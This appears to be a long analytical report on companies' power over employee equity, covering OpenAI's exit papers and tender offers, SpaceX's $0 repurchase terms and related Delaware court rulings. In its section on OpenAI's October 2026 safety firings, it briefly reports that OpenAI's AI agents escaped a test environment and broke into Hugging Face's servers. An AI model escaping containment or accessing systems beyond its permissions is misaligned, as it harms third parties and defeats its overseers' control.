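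The waiting period gives holders some protection because the company normally cannot repurchase a share until six months after delivering it. If the engineer leaves on 1 March and exercises the options on 20 April, the company may not buy those shares before 20 October, by which time its six-month window has closed. But the board can waive the wait, and the company can extend the window if it determines that accounting rules require a longer one.

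The repurchase right expired when SpaceX listed. Under the standard option agreement, staff terminated for Cause still lose any vested options they have not exercised.

### Unauthorised sales

SpaceX's award agreements bar holders from transferring shares, including by gift or pledge, without the board's consent. The company may refuse for any reason, and it warns that it does not intend to approve sales to buyers it considers "unfriendly", sales through a broker, or sales of only part of a holding. A holder who needs money for a house deposit would therefore have to find one buyer for all their shares, then offer the company the chance to buy them on the same terms.

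If a holder tries to transfer shares without consent, the transfer is void and, "at the Company's discretion", the holder forfeits their shares. The agreements define those shares to include any other company common stock the holder owns. Under a literal reading, someone who tried to give one share to a friend could lose all of them. Gifts to a family trust are exempt, and so are sales to the company or to its officers and directors.

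These rules also bind stock from earlier grants. Each new grant opens with a notice, in capital letters, that anyone who signs accepts the transfer restrictions for all the company stock they hold. The grant lapses if the recipient doesn't sign within 30 days, and few employees would turn it down to keep better terms on an earlier one. SpaceX is a Texas company, so Delaware's limit on later restrictions does not govern it, but the notice shows how a new grant agreement can restrict shares that employees already hold.

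### What SpaceX kept, and what lawyers consider unusual

The six-month repurchase right and the $0 price both appeared in the internal documents that TechCrunch described in March 2024. SpaceX's board kept both terms in the new plan it adopted that December, nine months after the press drew attention to them. Both terms appear in a public filing, which also confirms that part of TechCrunch's account, previously based on documents that readers could not see.

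The filing does not settle the other part, the tender ban. TechCrunch reported that the grounds for the ban included "an act of dishonesty against the company" and violating written policies. This wording overlaps with grounds (2) and (5) of the Cause definition, but the ban could apply to people who had never lost their jobs. The 2024 plan has no clause on tender offers, so someone who read only the plan would have missed the ban. SpaceX generally held sales twice a year, with itself as the buyer, and presumably put the ban in the papers for each one.

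One former SpaceX employee told TechCrunch that the company's terms "keep everyone under their control, even if they have left the company". The same person said SpaceX tried to make departing employees promise not to disparage it, using whatever incentive or threat it had. This is a single anonymous account, and it does not describe SpaceX taking a critic's shares.

Mary Russell, a lawyer who specialises in stock options, told TechCrunch that it "sounds unusual" to exclude people from a tender offer for cause. She also thought it unusual for a traditional venture-backed start-up to have a repurchase right over vested shares that did not depend on serious misconduct, but she did not make the same criticism of rights that apply only to misconduct. On her view, SpaceX's power to buy out a departing employee who has done nothing wrong at fair market value may be more unusual than its power to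 repurchase shares for $0, even though the $0 price does more damage.

Doug Brayley, the lawyer who told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over repurchases, seems to disagree with Russell, perhaps partly because they had different kinds of company in mind. Brayley was speaking of private companies in general, many of which never intend to list or are held by a few owners who want to keep outsiders out. Russell was speaking of venture-backed start-ups, where staff accept lower salaries because they expect to keep their shares until a sale or listing, and AI developers recruit on the same understanding.

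Neither lawyer said how many plans contain each term. OpenAI and SpaceX both gave themselves power over vested equity with little outside check, but they attracted attention because their terms shocked people, so they are not evidence that most large technology companies do the same. Requiring consent to transfers and cancelling unvested equity are ordinary terms, but a right to take vested equity without paying, with the company as sole judge, seems much less ordinary.

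### British good leavers and bad leavers

British private companies often have clauses that sort departing staff into "good leavers" and "bad leavers". The clauses usually sit in the articles of association, the British counterpart of a charter and bylaws, or in a shareholders' agreement. They typically require people who leave the company to offer their shares for sale. A good leaver, such as someone who falls seriously ill or is made redundant, receives fair value. A bad leaver, such as someone dismissed for gross misconduct, receives the lower of fair value and what they paid. An employee who paid £100 for shares now worth £50,000 would therefore receive £49,900 less as a bad leaver than as a good leaver.

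SpaceX's repurchase right had the same two-price design, but its lower price was harsher. A British bad leaver normally gets their own money back, while a SpaceX engineer who had spent $100,000 exercising options could lose that money as well as the gain. British clauses can be tougher in another respect, because many treat anyone who resigns in the first few years as a bad leaver, even without misconduct.

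Under British clauses, the company's auditors or another independent expert commonly settle a disputed valuation. Under SpaceX's plan, the board decides the value, and the public part of OpenAI's agreement provides no way to dispute a valuation. A British board can also often choose to treat a bad leaver as a good leaver. That discretion can only help the leaver, but it gives a departing employee a reason to stay quiet until the board has decided.

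### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class E stock, which goes to employees other than the co-founders, carries voting rights only on certain limited matters and has no economic rights. It is not the equity that matters here, because a holder who lost it would lose no money.

The value of staff equity lies in options, RSUs and the Class A stock they turn into. In *SEC Form 4*, Anthropic's finance chief, Rao (2026), reported exercising options on 830,000 shares at $1.299 each on 27 November 2026 and selling the shares the same day for about $90 to $92 each, a gain of roughly $74 million before tax. Under a rule like SpaceX's, a finding of Cause the day before would have eliminated those options.

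It is unknown whether Anthropic's plan contains such a rule. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement. A check of those exhibits would need to cover any standard award agreements as well as the plan, because SpaceX's $0 price appears only in its award agreements.

OpenAI's draft listing papers are confidential, so they do not make its current equity terms public. It is unknown whether its current plan contains limits equivalent to its 2024 promises about the old units. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, put the workforce at 4,000, which at that average implies about $6 billion in total stock pay.

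### The terms side by side

"Unknown" in the table means that the term is not established, so the company may or may not have the power.

| Company and document | Power to cancel vested equity | Repurchase price | Tender eligibility | Who decides | Review or appeal | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 Aestas agreement | Yes, if the holder signs no acceptable release or the company removes them as harmful | Fair Market Value; definition unknown | Manager chooses; no standard stated | Company or manager | None in the public clauses on removal and redemption | None in the public clauses; the 2024 release preserved charges to government agencies |
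| OpenAI, current plan | Unknown | Unknown | Two-year holding rule and $30 million cap in October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SpaceX, terms reported in March 2024 | Yes, after dismissal for cause | $0 for cause; otherwise unknown | Company could bar people for dishonesty or breach of policy | Company | Unknown | Unknown |
| SpaceX, 2024 plan and award agreements, before listing | Yes, after termination for Cause or an unauthorised transfer | Board's tax valuation; $0 for Cause, though the plan's own text conflicts with this | Not covered | Company on Cause; board on most other matters | Arbitration, but no review of good-faith board decisions | None in the plan or award agreements |
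| xAI, plans from before the merger | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; staff with vested equity could take cash in the merger | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | "Some employees" in February 2026; public market since November | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

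## What companies have done with these powers

Most of the public evidence about how companies use their power over staff equity concerns OpenAI. In 2024, after the press published its exit papers, OpenAI changed its rules on cancelling vested equity and then its rules on who could sell equity, all in little more than a month. There is far less evidence about other companies, although one software company openly barred some former staff from an equity sale that same year.

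### OpenAI's exit papers before May 2024

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, or else lose their vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, they had a week to decide.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence, and he refused to sign the company's paperwork. In a public statement that June, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo wrote that it was clear from the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. The equity was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more, and he told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical. OpenAI accepted his decision.

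The threat to exclude non-signers from future tender offers also mattered. A holder might have persuaded a court that OpenAI could not cancel pay already earned, but would still have needed a way to sell the units. Without access to tender offers, they would have had to wait for a stock market listing, and in early 2024 nobody knew when OpenAI would list, if ever.

OpenAI was already using this power. The company told individual staff as they left that the money from equity they already owned depended on a promise of silence. It made the same demand of people who had no complaint about the company, so this was a general policy that did not single out critics.

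### The apology and the May 2024 memo

After Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He apologised for the cancellation terms, writing that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Within days Vox published the documents. Gizmodo reported that they suggested Altman did know, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk.

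It is unclear from the signatures what Altman knew. He signed the 2023 operating agreement, but the non-disparagement promise was in a separate document, and a chief executive may sign a long agreement without reading every clause. Even so, he was responsible for the agreement, and OpenAI's staff had been enforcing its deadline in letters to people who left.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed its exit papers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also said it would remove the non-disparagement language from those papers and release former staff from existing promises. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said OpenAI was sorry for the distress it had caused "great people who have worked hard for us".

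The release had an exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee, so Bloomberg described the release as covering a majority of past employees. OpenAI's later statements left out the exception. In August a spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees" in May. If the mutual agreements were still in force, the spokesperson's statement was not quite right. The people those agreements bound may have been the ones with the most to say, since a departing employee usually needs a lawyer or some bargaining power to get a mutual promise.

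OpenAI said it had never cancelled vested units, although cancellation was automatic under the 2023 agreement for departing holders who did not sign in time. If that is true, either every departing holder signed in time, which would mean the threat worked well enough that OpenAI never had to carry it out, or the company let some people keep units that its own agreement had extinguished, which would mean the threat was partly a bluff.

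Kokotajlo's case doesn't show which is true. He resigned in April, so his 60 days would have ended between 31 May and 29 June. OpenAI sent its memo before 31 May.

The memo promised only that OpenAI would not cancel equity. The company could keep that promise and still repurchase a critic's equity or exclude the critic from the next tender offer.

### The first three tender offers

Former staff already had reason to worry about share sales. In February 2024, OpenAI completed its third tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the company had planned the sale for the previous year and then delayed it, so staff who had been counting on the money had to wait.

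In at least two of its first three tender offers, OpenAI let current employees sell up to $10 million each and former employees only $2 million, according to CNBC. Former employees also had to wait until a later date to sell, and OpenAI put those who had joined competitors on a separate track with worse terms. OpenAI said in its defence that every eligible holder got the same price.

Equal prices do not help former employees much if their cap is so much lower. In February 2024, a current OpenAI employee with $10 million of vested units could sell all of them, while a former employee with the same holding could sell only a fifth. The former employee had to hope that OpenAI would hold another sale, and that the price would not fall or the rules get worse before then.

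The second person may have done better. OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $157 billion by that October, and if the unsold $8 million had risen in line with it, the units would have been worth about $14.6 million. But no one could have known this in February. Even if former staff lost no money, they could no longer choose when to sell, and a gain on paper does not help someone who needs cash now for a house or a lawyer.

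A company may have ordinary reasons to favour current staff. It may hold sales mainly to keep people from leaving, and because an outside investor will buy only a limited amount of stock, each dollar that goes to a former employee leaves less for current staff. A rule that excludes only former employees who work for competitors is harder to explain this way, because other former employees have left too. It looks more like a penalty for joining a competitor.

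These tiers showed that OpenAI was willing to treat some owners of the same units much worse than others and could do so without breaking its agreement. No tier depended on what a holder had said about the company.

### The June 2024 reversal

OpenAI dropped most of these rules in June 2024, soon after CNBC reported former employees' worries about them. Current and former staff would have the same cap and could sell at the same time, and people working for competitors could take part. The company also promised not to use its power to force holders to sell their units back at fair market value. It kept one preference for current staff, who would come first if holders offered more stock than buyers wanted.

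The change was large for most former employees. It gave them equal access as a group, but that is not the same as promising that OpenAI would never exclude an individual. A company could let nearly all former staff sell on equal terms and still rule one person ineligible under a policy that applied to participants.

On 22 July, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked OpenAI to remove any other provisions that it could use against staff who criticised it in public. They gave the example of a power to keep employees from selling equity in a tender offer. If OpenAI would not, the senators asked why, and what internal protections kept it from using the provisions against whistleblowers.

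OpenAI replied on 31 July that it "has never canceled a current or former employee's vested equity". It repeated the promises it had made in May and July and said it had updated its documents, but it did not answer the question about tender offers.

The reply is odd because OpenAI had told its own staff only weeks earlier that former employees could now take part equally. It could have repeated that to the senators and added that it would never exclude anyone for criticism. Perhaps whoever drafted the reply reused an approved paragraph without noticing that it didn't answer the senators' question. Or OpenAI may have wanted to keep some freedom over who takes part in sales, for reasons unrelated to critics. The reply left former staff without the assurance the senators had asked for, but it does not show an intention to punish anyone.

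Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, sent his own letter the next day, focused on whether OpenAI's agreements stopped employees from reporting concerns to federal regulators. Whistleblowers had already complained to the SEC about this. According to The Washington Post, Grassley's staff had asked for the company's employment agreements but had not received them. The same day, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, "although it was never used". Like the reply to the five senators, his post covered cancellation but did not mention exclusion.

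### Sales from December 2024 to August 2026

The tender offer of December 2024 was the first real test of the new rules. Under the terms that Goldman described, a former employee's limit would have been at least $2 million, which was the maximum under the old rules.

The priority rule may not have affected anyone. SoftBank had agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock, and Field (2025), in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, puts the total sold at about $1.5 billion. If that figure is what holders actually sold, and not a rounded version of what SoftBank planned to buy, SoftBank could have bought all the stock they offered.

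OpenAI also seems to have kept its word about competitors. Goldman pointed out that three leaders of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, appeared to meet the criteria for selling any OpenAI shares they still owned, although they had left in 2021 to found what became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Anthropic would not say whether any of its employees took part, so this shows only that the published criteria did not exclude these three.

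The next sale was much larger. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported in August that current and former staff planned to sell to a group that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer Investment Group. By the time the sale closed that October, about 600 people had sold $6.6 billion of stock, according to 36氪, an average of $11 million each. That average is above the old cap of $10 million, so at least some sellers benefited from the higher limit of $30 million.

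In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. This gave the company slightly more incentive to leave a holder out, because it could keep the money it would have paid them, whereas an outside investor with a fixed sum to spend could use it to buy more stock from others.

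| Sale | Valuation | Buyer | Cap for current staff | Terms for former staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three offers, the last in February 2024 | $86 billion in the third | Thrive Capital led the third | $10 million in at least two offers | $2 million in at least two offers; later dates; worse terms for those at competitors |
| December 2024 | $157 billion | SoftBank | $10 million | $10 million, but only $2 million guaranteed |
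| October 2025 | About $500 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer and others | $30 million | Eligible; any difference in terms unknown |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | OpenAI | Unknown | Eligible; any difference in terms unknown |

The public has learned less about the rules as the sales have grown. Former staff and journalists followed the caps and priorities closely in 2024, when they were controversial. Reports on the 2026 sale gave the price and the total but not the terms for former staff. OpenAI may have treated current and former staff alike, or it may have gone back to treating them differently without anyone outside the company noticing.

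### Donations to charity

Holders also need OpenAI's consent to give equity away. The company organised donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped. After the December 2024 tender offer, it told employees to expect another round soon, but then postponed it indefinitely and did not hold one until November 2025. A source told Field that OpenAI was about 18 months late in keeping its promise. OpenAI had used the prospect of donating equity to attract recruits, and some people had joined partly for that reason.

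When the donation round finally came, holders had less time to decide than the 20 business days that US rules then required for a tender offer. OpenAI's email strongly recommended that they consult a tax or financial adviser, which was hard to do before the deadline. Some also had fewer units left to donate because they had sold in October, not knowing that a donation round was a month away.

Timing also affected the size of the gifts. Holders sold at about $430 a unit in the October tender offer, and a month later the fair market value was about $483, 12 per cent more. Field's source thought part of the rise came from OpenAI's restructuring, which reduced what the company might owe its nonprofit from future profits.

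The delay affected both current and former staff, and nothing suggests that OpenAI meant it as a punishment. But it shows how much equity holders can lose just because a company doesn't organise something. Employees raised the issue repeatedly in 2025, in Slack threads and at all-hands meetings, which is weak evidence against the idea that staff are too frightened to complain about equity at all. However, asking to give money to charity is a much safer complaint than saying that a product is dangerous.

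### Rippling's ban on competitors' staff

The clearest public example of a company excluding people from a share sale comes from outside AI. In 2024, Rippling, which makes payroll and human resources software, held a tender offer that let former employees sell shares unless they had gone to work for competitors such as Deel and Workday, according to TechCrunch.

A company may have a fair reason for such a rule. Sellers in a tender offer often receive confidential financial information to help them judge the price, and Rippling would not want Deel to see its figures. But it could deal with that risk less harshly, for instance by letting competitors' staff sell if they agreed not to see the most sensitive documents, or by having an independent adviser read those documents for them.

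Rippling excluded people because of where they worked, and there is no sign that it was reacting to criticism. The case is still relevant because a private company used its freedom to choose who could sell, and the people it excluded held vested shares and were not accused of misconduct.

At AI developers, a ban of this kind on competitors' staff could exclude critics without mentioning criticism. People who leave one developer because they disagree with its approach to safety often join another or start one, as Anthropic's founders did. The ban would therefore fall heavily on the people with the most informed objections, and the company could truthfully say that it applied the same rule to everyone.

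### Cases involving critics

No AI developer is publicly known to have cancelled a critic's vested equity, forced a critic to sell it back, or left a critic out of a tender offer because of what they said. Kokotajlo came closest to losing vested equity, and OpenAI withdrew the threat before the deadline.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the OpenAI team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people, lost equity that had not vested. OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*. Aschenbrenner gave a different explanation in an interview that thezvi summarised. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies and had shared it with the board after a serious security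 incident. He said human resources gave him a formal warning for this, and that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him he would only have received a warning if not for the memo.

The alleged leak was a planning document that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He said that he had removed the confidential parts first, and that the only sensitive line OpenAI could point to mentioned planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028, which was already public. These claims are only Aschenbrenner's side, and OpenAI had not answered them when thezvi wrote about them more than a week later.

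OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner just before his cliff, the date on which the first part of an equity grant vests. He stood to receive close to $1 million in equity. OpenAI offered to let him have it if he signed the exit papers, but he refused.

thezvi made two points about this offer that pull in different directions. Aschenbrenner had not yet earned the equity, so OpenAI was at least offering something of value in return for his signature, whereas Kokotajlo would only have kept what was already his. But if OpenAI chose the date of the dismissal so that it would have something to offer, then it used the vesting schedule itself to put pressure on him. Only the company's internal records could show why it acted when it did. The May memo would not have helped Aschenbrenner in any case, because it covered vested units only.

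The most recent dispute began around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit brought in by OpenAI to examine the incident independently.

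OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It denied that the firings were "about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

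The researchers gave their own accounts a week later:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job.
- Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it.
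- Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to their joint letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

In the letter, the three also denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press. They wrote that current staff had become "afraid to speak", and they feared that OpenAI might use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. Too little is public to say who is right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, noted early on that it was unclear whether what the researchers had allegedly shared was related to the company's safety incidents.

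Nothing is publicly known about the three former employees' equity, including how much of it had vested, whether OpenAI has tried to take any of it back, whether it asked them to sign a release, or whether they can take part in future sales. Neither side has raised the subject in public. The three published a detailed criticism of OpenAI within about a week of losing their jobs, which suggests that they had not signed an agreement to stay silent. They may have refused to sign one, or OpenAI may have kept its 2024 promise to stop asking for one.

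Press reports are much better at revealing rules than individual decisions. Hundreds of people receive the same exit papers or tender terms, and any one of them can pass a copy to a journalist. A decision to leave out one person may be recorded in a single email or not at all. Before May 2024, people who signed OpenAI's release also could not acknowledge that it existed, according to Vox. The lack of reported cases from that period is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

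The lack of public complaints is better evidence for the years since OpenAI released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. Several of them, including Kokotajlo and others who signed the Right to Warn letter, have since criticised the company openly. They would have been free to complain, and would have had a strong motive to, if OpenAI had shut them out of the sales in December 2024, October 2025 or August 2026. No such complaint has become public. OpenAI has probably not made a practice of excluding its best-known critics, though this is weaker evidence about people who are less well known or who would rather not draw attention to how much money they have.

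OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang weeks after completing its last known share sale in August 2026. If they still hold vested shares, they will not find out whether they can sell them until the company holds another tender offer or goes public.

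## How courts treat a company's discretion over equity

A critic shut out of a share sale would probably sue first for breach of contract, and Delaware law would often govern the claim. Aestas was a Delaware LLC, and many technology start-ups incorporate there.

Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act* gives the people who write an LLC agreement very wide freedom, including the freedom under section 18-1101 to remove fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that managers otherwise owe to owners. But they can't remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise that neither side will act arbitrarily or unreasonably to deprive the other of what it bargained for. Every Delaware contract includes this covenant, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Implied Duty of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* (2010), so it also applies to a corporation's option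 plan or RSU agreement.

### What the covenant adds to a contract

The implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing is much narrower than its name suggests, because courts use it only to fill gaps in a contract. When the contract doesn't cover an event, the court asks what the two sides would have agreed to if they had discussed it when they signed. Courts will not use the covenant to contradict a written term. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Implied Contractual Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* describes a court refusing to use it to contradict the terms of an LLC agreement.

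The covenant also does not restore fiduciary duties that an agreement has removed. In *Khan v. Warburg Pincus*, for example, doctors who had co-founded CityMD, an urgent care company, challenged an amendment to the LLC agreement. Private equity funds held 60 per cent of the company, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Court of Chancery Decision Demonstrates Limitations*. The agreement had let minority owners join a sale on the same terms as the funds, and the amendment removed that right. The doctors argued that this breached the covenant. In April 2025 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, dismissed that claim and two others, as Halper, Marshall and Morales Barron explain in *Chancery Court Dismisses Claims Relating to Sale of Company*. A promise of equal treatment in a sale may therefore give staff little protection if the majority can amend it.

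### The Booz Allen redemptions

In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), the leading case on redemption, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled three to two for the consulting firm Booz Allen against two retired partners.

Joseph Nemec retired in March 2006, after nearly 36 years at the firm, with 76,000 shares from its stock plan. For two years he could make the company buy them at book value (net assets per share). After that, the company could redeem them at book value at any time. By March 2008 the board knew that selling the government consulting business to the Carlyle Group would bring shareholders over $700 a share. In April, before the sale closed, the company redeemed the shares of Nemec and a colleague, Gerd Wittkemper, at about $162. This cost Nemec roughly $41 million. The two redemptions added nearly $60 million to what the working shareholders, including the directors, received.

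The majority found no gap in the plan to fill, because the plan expressly set the price and timing of a redemption. It reasoned that the retirees could not reasonably have expected, when they entered the plan, to share in a sale after the company's redemption right began. Booz Allen's chairman had told Nemec that letting the two men keep their shares until the sale was an "easy moral decision", but the majority gave this remark no weight because it came decades after the bargain. The majority also rejected the claim that the directors breached their fiduciary duties. The redemption right existed only in the stock plan, so the plan alone defined what the directors owed the retirees when exercising that right.

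Justices Jacobs and Berger dissented. In their view, a company that has an express power still breaches the covenant if it uses the power to hurt the other side without serving any legitimate interest of its own. They thought the complaint met that test, because the $60 million went to other shareholders and Booz Allen itself gained nothing. The majority replied that those shareholders could have sued if the directors had favoured the retirees.

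The ruling makes it harder for a critic to challenge a company that redeems their equity cheaply before a listing. A low price leaves more for the remaining shareholders, and the company can give that as its reason whatever its actual motive. But no one in *Nemec* claimed that Booz Allen was punishing the retirees for something they had said, so the court did not decide whether a retaliatory motive would have changed the result.

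### Silence and dismissal before a price rise

Two older cases from outside Delaware also involved staff who sold their shares back just before the price rose. In one, *Jordan v. Duff and Phelps* (1987), an analyst resigned and sold his shares back to his employer at book value, about $23,000. Days later the firm announced a merger that would have made the shares worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The federal appeals court in Chicago let his case go ahead, because a closely held company that buys stock from an employee must disclose important facts. Judge Posner dissented, arguing that the analyst had no contractual right to stay at the firm and benefit from the merger.

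New York's highest court took a view closer to Posner's in *Gallagher v. Lambert* (1989). Gallagher's employer dismissed him three weeks before the formula for buying back his shares was due to become more generous. He received $89,000 and calculated that the new formula would have given him about $3 million. The court held that he had agreed to a buyback if his employment ended for any reason, and that the company owed him no further duty as a shareholder.

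The cases may differ because the analyst could have withdrawn his resignation if he had known about the merger, while Gallagher could not have prevented his dismissal. A holder whose company forces a redemption is in Gallagher's position, because they could not refuse to sell even if they knew the company's plans.

### How much "sole discretion" matters

The wording of a power affects how closely a court will examine its use. In a footnote to the *Nemec* dissent, Justice Jacobs wrote that exercising a contractual right to harm someone, without gaining anything by it, is arguably bad faith "unless the contract expressly allows the exercise for any (or even no) reason". The footnote also cites a case in which the implied covenant of good faith could limit a power to remove a general partner, because the contract did not say that the decision was in the limited partners' "sole discretion".

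The dissent also relied on *Desert Equities v. Morgan Stanley Leveraged Equity* (1993), which is probably the closest Delaware precedent to exclusion from a tender offer. A general partner could leave an investor out of a deal if the investor's participation would have a "material adverse effect". It left out Desert Equities, which alleged retaliation for a lawsuit by one of its affiliates. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the general partner had to use its discretion reasonably. Whether it had done so was a question of fact, so a company usually cannot end such a case just by pointing to the clause.

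On this reasoning, OpenAI's power under the 2023 agreement to choose who could take part in tender offers may have been easier to challenge than some of its harsher powers. The redemption clause gave the company "sole and absolute discretion", but the tender clause stated no standard for the manager's choice of participants. A holder could argue that the drafters knew how to reserve unlimited discretion and did not do so for tenders. That argument would fail if the missing pages contain a general clause giving the manager sole discretion over everything.

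Even a grant of "sole discretion" does not cancel other promises in the same document. In *Walker v. FRP Investors GP, LLC*, Zurn (2025) cited a 2024 decision in which a duty to make commercially reasonable efforts limited such a grant, and applied the same principle to a former finance chief's equity.

### Why the former finance chief won

Cory Walker was the first chief financial officer of Foundation Risk Partners, an insurance broker backed by the private equity firm Warburg Pincus. Warburg became dissatisfied with his work, and the company replaced him in October 2020. If he had left, the general partner could have bought out all his units. Friends at the company persuaded the general partner to let him stay in a nominal role and keep the units. He eventually received $50.7 million for them, compared with the $9.7 million he would have received in a buyout. Nobody disputed that the general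 partner had the right to buy him out, so such a clause can cost a holder $41 million without any breach of contract.

The lawsuit was about the dilution of Walker's incentive units, which entitled him to a share of a pool of money when investors sold the company. In February 2022 the general partner issued more of these units to other people. The new units shared only in the part of the pool above a "threshold value". Walker was entitled to about 15 per cent of the money below the threshold and 12 per cent of the money above it, so a lower threshold meant that his share fell sooner.

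The general partner set the threshold at $110.7 million, using a valuation from 31 December. The partnership agreement required a reasonable estimate of what a negotiated sale would bring "immediately prior to the issuance". By mid-February Warburg had newer figures showing that the company was worth more, but the general partner did not use them. It argued that it had "full and complete discretion" to manage the business and could consider whatever interests it wished. It also pointed out that the agreement made its decisions on fair market value "final and binding".

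Vice Chancellor Zurn rejected these arguments because the specific valuation rules limited the general grant of discretion. If the general partner could decide what "immediately" meant, it could use a valuation of any age. The court found that the right threshold was $126.2 million and awarded Walker $416,249 plus interest.

This is encouraging for a SpaceX holder whose plan makes the board's good-faith decisions "final, binding and conclusive", though Texas law may differ. A board that must value shares by a stated method still has to follow it. But Walker's contract called for the general partner's own reasonable estimate, so the court set aside both sides' experts and worked from one of Warburg's internal spreadsheets rather than an independent price. It also cut the spreadsheet's valuation multiple from 18 times earnings to 16, because Warburg had never thought the higher figure was realistic.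 Under a clause like this, a holder can insist on the value the company honestly believed the shares had, but not on the price the market might have paid.

### Forfeiture for joining a competitor

Courts are even more willing to enforce a forfeiture if the contract specifies what will trigger it. The main authority is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024). Six partners left the financial firm in 2010 and 2011 and, according to the firm, joined competitors within a year. Under their agreement, the firm would pay part of their money over the four years after they left, but could stop paying if they competed. Each lost between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million.

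The Court of Chancery had treated the clause like a noncompete agreement and found it unreasonable. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. A noncompete can keep someone out of their profession, but these partners could work anywhere if they gave up the payment. Staying away from competitors was a condition of that payment, and they had not met it. The court said it would enforce such terms between sophisticated parties unless there was "unconscionability, bad faith, or other extraordinary circumstances".

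Partnership law influenced the decision, since it expressly permits penalties and forfeitures that courts might refuse to enforce in an ordinary contract. Section 18-306 of the LLC Act has a matching provision. But eleven months later, Seitz (2024), in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, applied the same approach to RSUs at an ordinary corporation. Rutledge was a plant manager at a car parts company on a salary of $109,000. After he joined a competitor, the company demanded the proceeds of eight years of stock awards, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Chief Justice Seitz saw no difference in principle between withholding a payment and demanding it back. The court left open whether it would review a clawback so long and so costly that an unsophisticated worker had no real choice. In 2025 the federal appeals court handling Rutledge's case followed this ruling and found the clause enforceable,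 according to the National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Rules Forfeiture-for-Competition Clauses Under Delaware Law Enforceable* (2025).

Cantor Fitzgerald's agreement also barred former partners from making disparaging comments about the firm to the media for a set period. The managing partner decided in good faith, "in its sole and absolute discretion", whether someone had broken this rule, and a former partner who broke it could lose the same deferred money. The Delaware Supreme Court did not rule on the disparagement term because the condition on competing was enough to decide the appeal.

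A company would argue that the same logic covers speech, because the critic knew that speaking would mean forfeiting equity and chose to speak, just as the partners chose to compete. The critic could reasonably answer that the court enforced the partners' forfeiture partly because it did not deprive the public of anyone's services, while a forfeiture for warning about a dangerous product could deprive the public of the warning. Delaware courts will override a contract for a public interest "even stronger than freedom of contract", and safety information could plausibly qualify. But the critic would be asking for an exception to a rule that the court has recently extended.

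When one of the six partners, Brad Ainslie, refused to sign a release of claims that the firm had requested, the firm withheld his base payment as well. The Court of Chancery sided with the firm on this point, and Ainslie did not appeal. OpenAI could have cited that ruling to support its own release condition, although a waiver of claims is easier to defend than a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

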